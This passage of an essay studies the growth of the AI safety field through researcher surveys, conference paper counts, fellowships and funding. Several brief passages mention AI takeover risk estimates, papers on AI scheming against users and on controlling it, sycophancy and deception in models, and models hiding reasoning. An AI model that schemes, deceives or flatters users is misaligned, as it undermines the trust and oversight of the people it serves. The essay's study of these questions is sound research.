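| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 | – | 69% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 (1,329 for this question) | 15% | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 figure at 47%, and *2022 AI expert survey results* puts it at 49%. Either way, approval rose about 20 percentage points in three years and then stopped rising.

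Zhang and colleagues warned that their new definition might explain some of the rise. They described safety as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following the operator's intentions. The 2016 survey had described it as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, with long-term existential risk as one example. But the rise was probably real, because AI Impacts kept the 2016 definition and got almost the same result in 2022 as Zhang and colleagues had in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI Impacts also tried adding research on biased models to the examples in 2023, which made no significant difference.

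Views may have changed since 2019 even though the answers have stayed about the same, because the question asks for a comparison with the present. If society was doing more about safety in 2023 than in 2019, people who gave the same answer in both years wanted more done in total in 2023.

Surveys may also underrepresent the researchers whose opinions matter most for a career. In the 2019 survey, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite their papers) than people who ignored the invitation, and were more likely to work at universities. The results therefore give too little weight to highly cited researchers and to companies, which have a lot of influence over hiring.

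### Support for safety research, doubts about the danger

Many researchers who support safety work don't share the fears that started the field. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 people who answered one question thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the general public's concerns in mind. In the same survey, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

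A University College London survey seems to show much less worry. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

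O'Donovan and colleagues cite the 3% to counter the safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". But the question asked only for each researcher's biggest worry, so the figure leaves out those who worry about such risks but worry more about something else. A researcher who puts a 10% chance on extinction and thinks widespread misinformation is certain could reasonably answer "misinformation". Even the survey team, in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says that the language of existential risk seems to have spread from a niche into the mainstream.

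For a much smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 replies. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. That question is about the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring whether researchers respect safety work.

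Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field suggests that safety advocates begin by explaining the basics. That might help, but people who already think the subject is silly have little reason to read about it.

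The newest survey suggests that AI researchers have become more worried, although it and a 2023 survey asked different questions and so don't measure a change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, by AI Impacts, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would.

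### Approving of safety research and doing it

Researchers can want society to prioritise safety without working on it themselves. In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted safety to have more priority, while 15% described themselves as "very familiar (worked on the topic)", even though the survey's definition was broad enough to include most research on reliability.

The 2023 survey came closer to asking what researchers would choose to work on. It summarised Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. A student who hears these views has a good reason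 to pick an easier problem.

Surveys can ask researchers what they would do, as Zhang and colleagues did with those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of these, 75% said they would avoid such work themselves if their organisation took it up, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Nobody seems to have asked supporters of safety research whether they would switch to it or hire someone who had. An experiment could test hiring by asking members of hiring committees to rate pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one lists a safety paper and the other a capabilities paper from the same conference.

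### Hinton, Bengio and later endorsements

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, which gave them a standing among deep-learning researchers that Russell lacked. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun did not join them, and Field cites him as someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero.

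At the end of that month, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of other AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Few scientific movements have gained so many high-status supporters in one day. According to Frickel and Gross's theory, a movement is more likely to succeed with such supporters.

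The statement had less support among students than among the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with its wording in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Although the polls were taken at different times, the student result is relevant because field-builders hope to recruit people like these.

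Later endorsements went further. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. This is strong evidence that people inside these companies can now voice such worries openly, which Krueger's labmates would hardly have expected in 2013. But it isn't evidence that their work has changed, since Pachocki and many others signed while helping to build the systems that worried them.

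From 9 to 11 November 2026, Hinton hosted three public lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano began by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% and said that AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now", according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

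Christiano's message could affect careers by making capabilities work less respectable, even if it doesn't make safety work more respected, because students choosing between the two compare them. It could also discourage students from safety research. Someone who believes a takeover is likely within three years may see little point in starting a five-year PhD on alignment, and may go into politics or campaigning instead.

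### Did researchers' choices change?

No published study seems to have tracked machine-learning researchers' job choices before and after these endorsements. The Harvard study compared people's views before and after an event, and Field surveyed respondents' opinions before and after they read a short passage, but neither tracked what people later worked on.

Conference papers give a better idea of what researchers do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. It separated work on misalignment and the safety of advanced AI from related subjects, such as fairness and general reliability.

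| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The biggest jump, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came in 2024. The deadlines for all three 2023 conferences had passed before the extinction statement, so 2024 was the first year it could have affected submissions. The timing therefore fits the idea that the endorsements mattered, but it fits a delayed effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 equally well, because researchers needed time to turn a new kind of model into finished papers.

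ChatGPT's release, Hinton's resignation and the statement all came between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. Over that period, support for prioritising safety rose by one percentage point, and the share of respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but there is no sign that famous scientists won over the sceptics. If their endorsements changed anyone's choices, they more likely did so by making it easier for researchers who already approved of safety work to start doing it.

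The disagreement among the three Turing Award winners could help test whether a famous scientist's views matter most to people nearby. If they do, safety's share of papers should have risen faster at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, than at LeCun's New York University. Mila has 46 safety papers, second only to MATS with 48, though this count overstates Mila's output because it includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. New York University had its own safety groups by 2022, which would complicate the comparison.

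### Is safety growing faster than AI research?

The growth of the conferences explains only part of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2022 share, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025, but there were 744.

The number of people working on safety full time has grown much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety in 2025 and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures come from a list of organisations whose staff numbers were guessed from their websites, LinkedIn and publications.

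Part of that increase comes from better counting. The analysis fits annual growth rates of 21% to technical staff and about 30% to non-technical staff. Over three years, 30% growth would turn 100 people into about 220, far short of 500, so adding organisations missing from the earlier list probably accounts for much of the rest. The new total may still be an undercount. The list includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one commenter put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another commenter, judging by how much earlier estimates had to rise, thought the true total could be 50–100% higher.

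A third commenter suggested that the number of people working on capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year. The number of papers accepted at the three conferences grew by 35% a year between 2022 and 2025, which is consistent with that estimate. If both growth rates are right, full-time safety researchers became a smaller share of the field over those three years, even though safety papers became a much larger share of its output.

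This is because most of the new papers come from outside the safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The method misses roughly a tenth of such links, but even allowing for that, more than 80% of the papers came from people with no visible connection to the organisations that run fellowships and prizes. These researchers don't appear in the count of full-time staff, and many may never call themselves safety researchers. Their papers are the best evidence so far that safety has become a normal subject in machine learning.

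### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a large public grant programme, has also tried to bring in outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with companies, charities and other governments. The UK government announced an advisory board that included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding was £27 million, so the average project could receive about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total.

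Interest in funding from the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* was broad, with fewer than two applications per institution on average. The call for applications welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but the institute's announcement doesn't separate them from applicants who had worked on it for years. The money, up to £1 million a project, will also have attracted applicants, as with the Open Phil AI Fellowship.

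Of the three projects that the institute describes in detail, one is from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI, so it brought no newcomers to AI safety. Another is from the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. They look like the outsiders the programme wanted.

The third, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test a method of training neural networks that Silverstein had already helped develop. The aim is to make the result of training more predictable, and so easier to steer towards safety. The team will also check whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, which would help capabilities too. Myers's work on biomedical grants suggests that such projects are common because it costs much less to interest scientists in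 a topic close to what they already do.

The UK AI Security Institute could test whether the grants changed anyone's research direction by comparing the funded teams with the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down. The February announcement promised a second round in the summer, but the institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to offer other academic grants.

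### Other explanations for the growth

Prestige is only one possible reason for the rise in safety papers. Direct philanthropic funding is another, but it explains little of the rise. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest charitable funder in the count, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total. It gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly three times as much, but its grants came too late to explain papers at 2024 and 2025 conferences.

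Jobs are a stronger candidate explanation. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise enough money but couldn't find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. A student who hears this has a good reason to write a safety paper, whatever their professors think of the subject. The effect of jobs is hard to separate from that of prestige, because professors may also think better of a topic that gets their students well-paid jobs.

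Public alarm about AI has been high for some time. In five American polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But in the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. Public alarm probably affects researchers more through the governments and companies that respond to it than directly.

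Some of the growth must be relabelling. A language model that reads only titles and abstracts will count a paper as safety research if its authors describe it that way, and they have more reason to do so once the subject is popular. But relabelling can't explain all of the growth, because safety's share would still have more than quadrupled even if half of the safety papers in 2026, and none in 2022, were ordinary work under a new label.

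More capable models are probably the biggest cause. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 73% of the safety papers. Researchers can study all four on existing models, and alignment training also helps make chatbots useful. Warnings about an AI takeover probably didn't draw in most of the newcomers. Only 43 papers, under 2% of the total, cover AI systems that scheme against their users or ways to control such systems, though researchers publish much of this work outside the main conferences.

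The same progress in AI also helped produce the endorsements. Hinton has said that the abilities of new language models changed his mind about how soon AI could surpass people. The students who began writing safety papers in 2023 may have been reacting to the same models, in which case many of them would have started without his endorsement.

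## What can go wrong when a field recruits through prestige?

A prestigious fellowship helps its holder get many kinds of job, including jobs making AI systems more capable. Critics of field-building also worry that researchers who want esteem may choose impressive topics over more important ones, that selective programmes may shut out able people with unusual backgrounds, and that the field may need mentors and managers more than it needs young researchers.

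### Safety training that leads to capabilities work

MATS accepts that recruiting people who end up advancing capabilities is a "real and important" concern. Defenders of field-building often reply that it can still lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme trains another 1,000, half of whom go into each field. The ratio then falls from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500). One person who made this argument on a forum thought an even split was "very pessimistic".

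The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is a sensible measure if progress in each field is proportional to the number of people in it, because the ratio then determines how much safety work gets done before AI reaches any given level of ability. If AI would reach that level in ten years without the programme, 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 person-years of work by then. With the programme, AI would reach it in about nine and a half years, but 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 person-years of work.

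However, the argument leaves out any harm from faster progress in capabilities. In this example, the more capable AI arrives almost six months sooner, so governments have that much less time to prepare, no matter how many safety researchers there are. Some research also takes a fixed amount of time, and extra people can't speed it up.

The argument also assumes that everyone contributes equally. If a people go into safety and b go into capabilities, and the safety recruits are average, the ratio stays at 10:1 when each capabilities recruit does the work of k average capabilities researchers, where

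k = 10 × a / b.

With an even split, k is 10. That is high, but not absurd for people who got through a very selective programme, especially if a few star researchers matter as much in capabilities as Epoch AI believes. If eight people go into safety for each one who goes into capabilities, k is 80, which is much harder to believe.

It matters a great deal how many recruits end up working on capabilities. In the alumni survey by MATS, only 1.4% of respondents (one of 72) said they did. MATS had first published a figure of 7%, then removed two people who had not finished the programme in time to count and two who had replied late. Including the two late replies gives 4.1% (three of 74), which MATS considers misleading because it would still exclude other alumni who replied late.

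Even 4.1% may be too low, since alumni who had left safety were probably less likely to reply. The answers also depend on how people describe their own work. According to MATS, the three people who ticked "capabilities" included one on Anthropic's pretraining team, who clearly belongs in that category, and one working on "AI safety-boosting startups", who is harder to classify.

Someone from MATS later said in a forum discussion that, in its long-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS has reported, about 10% would work in capabilities, seven times the survey's figure. The same person guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they thought ten "isn't crazy". An 8:1 split is very good under either estimate, but both estimates are opinions.

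More seriously, the ratio argument credits the programme with every fellow's career. Suppose 890 of 1,000 fellows go into safety and 110 into capabilities. If 900 of them would have gone into safety anyway, the programme has made the safety field smaller by 10 people, and its credential may have helped some of the 110 get capabilities jobs. A programme that mostly admits people already committed to safety can gain little from each of them, and it may lose some to capabilities. Evaluations therefore need to compare alumni with rejected applicants on how many go into capabilities, as well as how many go into safety.

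One critic doubted that alumni were the right people to count. They wrote that, on a loose definition, concern about extinction led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, building the field has probably done far more harm than good so far. The critic wasn't sure the companies should count. A fair tally would also have to include the safety research these companies pay for and an estimate of who would have built similar companies without them. But the example shows that a few founders can do more harm or good than hundreds of ordinary alumni.

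Another commenter questioned whether everyone in a "safety" job belongs on the safety side of the ratio. Methods that control today's models also make them more useful, so they may speed up capabilities, and they may not work on much more powerful systems. The commenter thought MATS focused too much on such methods, but added that this wasn't obviously a mistake.

### Do researchers pick topics that look good?

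A reader of the forum post *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* asked which of two problems it described. Researchers might be adjusting their opinions to suit outsiders, or they might be choosing work that impresses other safety researchers, such as ever more elaborate studies of extinction risk, over dull work that does more good, such as lobbying in Washington. Seeking mainstream approval would worsen the first problem but might relieve the second.

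Machine-learning reviewers like results they can measure, and a good score on a safety test isn't always evidence of safety. Richard Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and gave each model a single capability score:

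capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Each z is the model's standardised result on one test. The weights w capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

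| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
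| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks measure general ability about as well as tests designed for that purpose. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable, so a researcher who reduces it is probably achieving something that ordinary progress wouldn't have.

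These correlations compare different models, but many safety papers compare methods on the same model. A method could make one model more truthful without making it better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence fits its results. The score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but it can still be a fair way to compare methods for improving a single model's confidence estimates. A high correlation in the table is therefore a good reason to question a company's claim that its new model is safer, but a weaker reason to dismiss a paper that uses the benchmark.

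The problem can also arise without any attempt to please the mainstream. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks most closely tied to capability, is popular in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. According to *Safetywashing*, this research had caught on among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not much elsewhere.

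*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take a job the community admires, and then read and write papers within the same circle. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Its close networks and shared jargon give it influence but also risk "epistemic monoculture", in which everyone makes the same assumptions.

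An ethnography can show how such a monoculture might arise, but not how many good ideas the field has missed because of it. This one also covers a particular community, and most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences now come from outside that community. The risk of a monoculture is greater in the fellowships, where members of the community choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows.

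Fellows' research topics are easier to measure. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentors that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly and labels each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Such lists are good evidence of whether training is concentrated on a few topics, but they can't show why. Mentors may offer a popular topic because it brings them esteem, because it is important, or because a beginner can finish a project on it in three months.

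Interpretability shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work on problems it could tackle directly. Anthropic's team, which used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

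That could mean a fashionable topic had attracted too many people. But Lindsey gives other reasons for Anthropic's change, including models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and real cases of misbehaviour that the company needs to investigate. Those reasons were weaker in 2023, so the original bet may have been sound at the time. Fellows who learned interpretability then can still use much of it, since looking inside models is one way to detect reasoning they don't write down.

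If insularity is the problem, more mainstream attention should help. An anonymous reviewer at NeurIPS doesn't need a recommendation from a safety researcher and has no reason to protect a popular idea. Outside critics can raise objections that insiders would rather not hear, as the ICML 2026 position-paper award showed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends that researchers share their materials publicly, document their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their methods, so outsiders can check the work without having to trust its source.

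Reviewers would still tend to favour a better benchmark score. Ren and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This would take little extra work, because capability scores already exist for many models, and it would help reviewers judge whether a better safety score reflects more than general capability. But it wouldn't help theoretical work that has no benchmark, and a researcher who wants mainstream esteem will still have a reason to avoid such work.

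### Who gets left out?

Selecting applicants by elite credentials, such as a degree from a famous university, can raise the average ability of a programme's recruits and still exclude most of the able applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are able. If 30 of the able applicants and 45 of the others went to an elite university, a programme that considers only those 75 raises the share of able candidates from 10% to 40%, but it excludes 70 of the 100 able applicants.

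None of the main fellowships seems to publish acceptance rates by university or country, so the evidence is patchy. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists the effect of academic background as a question its dataset could help answer. The Open Phil AI Fellowship was concentrated at Berkeley and Stanford, but those universities also have many of the strongest machine-learning students. Without data on who applied, nobody can tell how much of the concentration came from the selectors' choices.

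ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that American universities and companies lead the field, and that Chinese organisations are less prominent in safety than in other AI research. Language, politics and local funding probably contribute more to these national differences than selection by fellowships, which can't be the main cause because most researchers never apply for one. Still, a student in a country with few safety researchers will find it harder to get a reference from one, and MATS applicants with such a reference were more likely to be accepted.

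The evidence on degrees is more encouraging. Among alumni who answered the MATS survey, 40% had only a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers programmes for people outside the usual academic and company routes, and most of them say that applicants need neither a PhD nor machine-learning publications. Dropping a formal requirement doesn't prove that people without a PhD get in, but MATS's figures suggest that many do.

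Established professionals face a different problem, the cost of taking part. MATS pays a stipend of about $17,700 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. Someone earning $250,000 a year would give up about $58,000 in salary in that time, and might have to resign from a permanent job without knowing whether another would follow. A recent graduate risks much less. One commenter on a proposal to recruit mid-career people thought this sacrifice was partly good because it selects for commitment, but admitted that it also excludes committed people with families to support.

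Programmes have attracted few senior people. In 2023 MATS reported that about 10% of its fellows were postdocs and that it wanted more. It was relying on the rest of the safety community to reach them, but said the community didn't seem to be doing so. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, took more senior fellows in 2024 and reported that this led to more sophisticated and complete research. This is the organisers' own judgement of a single cohort, and the research may also have improved because they had already run the fellowship for two years.

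New programmes have begun to fill this gap. The additions cleverhack recorded in November 2026 include a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, which can last as little as six weeks, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Another experiment, Praxis, did not take applications. Its organisers used competition results to find the most successful debaters of the past decade and invited them to two days of talks about AI safety.

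Praxis reached people who would never have applied to a fellowship, but it selected them by a mark of elite status in another field, so they were still an elite group. Work tests like those MATS uses are fairer to people with no famous name on their CV, though they take applicants several hours. MATS could check how fair its own process is by seeing whether applicants from well-known universities are more likely to get an offer than others with the same test scores.

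### Are mentors and managers scarcer than researchers?

Recruiting more young talent may do little good if nobody has time to supervise them. In the 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, a shortage of senior people was a major reason that organisations with money to hire still turned juniors away. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality drops. At some large organisations, by contrast, senior staff could have taken on more people, but headcount rules stopped them.

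By a rough calculation, the mentor shortage could be serious. MATS planned for 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026. At that ratio, the 2,000 or more people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 would need about 1,700 mentors. The best available estimate is that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025. That estimate is probably too low, many mentors work on safety only part of the time, and some supervise several fellows at once. But even if all 600 became mentors, each would need to take more than three fellows a year.

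A prestigious programme can ease or worsen the shortage of mentors. It attracts more juniors, who need mentors, but a field that mainstream researchers respect may also attract professors who can supervise from the start. They already run machine-learning laboratories, so they need to learn about safety but not how to lead research. The shortage is therefore a reason to care more about the field's standing among senior researchers and less about how many students want a fellowship.

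Other people in the field argue that it lacks generalists more than researchers. They mean people who can run programmes, recruit staff, manage projects, talk to journalists or start organisations. In spring 2026, the founders of a residency for such people counted about 20 research fellowships but about seven for other kinds of work, which expected around 300 fellows that year. Organisations told them that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer qualified applicants.

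These figures come from people with a programme to promote, and they rest partly on anecdotes. Employers may also ask so much of generalists that few people could fill the vacancies. But the claim fits how prestige works. A student who is good at organising can follow a well-known path to a research job, with a recognised credential at each step, and there has been no similar path for managers. If organisers are scarce and junior researchers are plentiful, the field loses out each time a famous research fellowship attracts an organiser, even if that person counts as one of the fellowship's successes.

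Research training can be useful to managers. One person with long hiring experience said he would rather promote a researcher than hire an experienced manager from outside, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't teach an outsider enough to set technical priorities. A former civil servant agreed, after a failed attempt to teach mathematics to non-technical staff at a charity. Their argument applies best to jobs that involve directing research. It is much weaker for jobs such as organising conferences or speaking to the press, which are among those that organisations say they can't fill.

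The Generator Residency, which began in June 2026 with room for 15–30 people, is an attempt to give generalists a credential of their own. During the three-month programme, residents carry out a practical project, such as setting up a conference or a grant scheme. cleverhack traces two new programmes to it, M3 and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. A few good organisers may open the field to many others, though it is too early to know whom these programmes will place.

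### What happens when AI agents do alignment research?

AI agents can now do some of the work that fellowships train people to do. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

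People had already described the failures well enough to measure them. Choosing what to measure is a separate skill, and *Safetywashing* shows that experienced people often get it wrong. An agent that raises a model's score on a poor safety benchmark may only make the model more capable. So as agents get better at raising scores, researchers who can tell whether a score measures safety become more valuable, and those who mainly run experiments for someone else become less so.

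Employers interviewed by MATS expected something similar even before this result. They still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research plan, but within two to five years they expected less demand for juniors who do technical work to someone else's design, and more for people with good research judgement. They also said experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that somebody then has to rewrite.

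These are forecasts, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate its earlier ones were. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues) drew on 31 similar interviews that MATS carried out in early 2024. When a reader asked about the track record, MATS replied that its earlier description of the types of researcher employers want still seemed about right, though demand was shifting from people who carry out experiments towards those who set new directions.

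The value of a new recruit also depends on how soon AI agents can do most of the research. If that happens in three years, a student who needs two years of training will have one year for useful research, while an established machine-learning researcher who needs six months to learn about safety will have two and a half. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and would therefore already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

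Another commenter disagreed, arguing that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge and so no longer need five years of experience to be useful. If the student in the example could get ready in one year instead of two, the useful time before agents took over would double. The commenter also thought that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research. If so, automated research changes the value of a recruit less than it seems to, but programmes that select and train almost everyone for research are preparing them for the less important part of the job.
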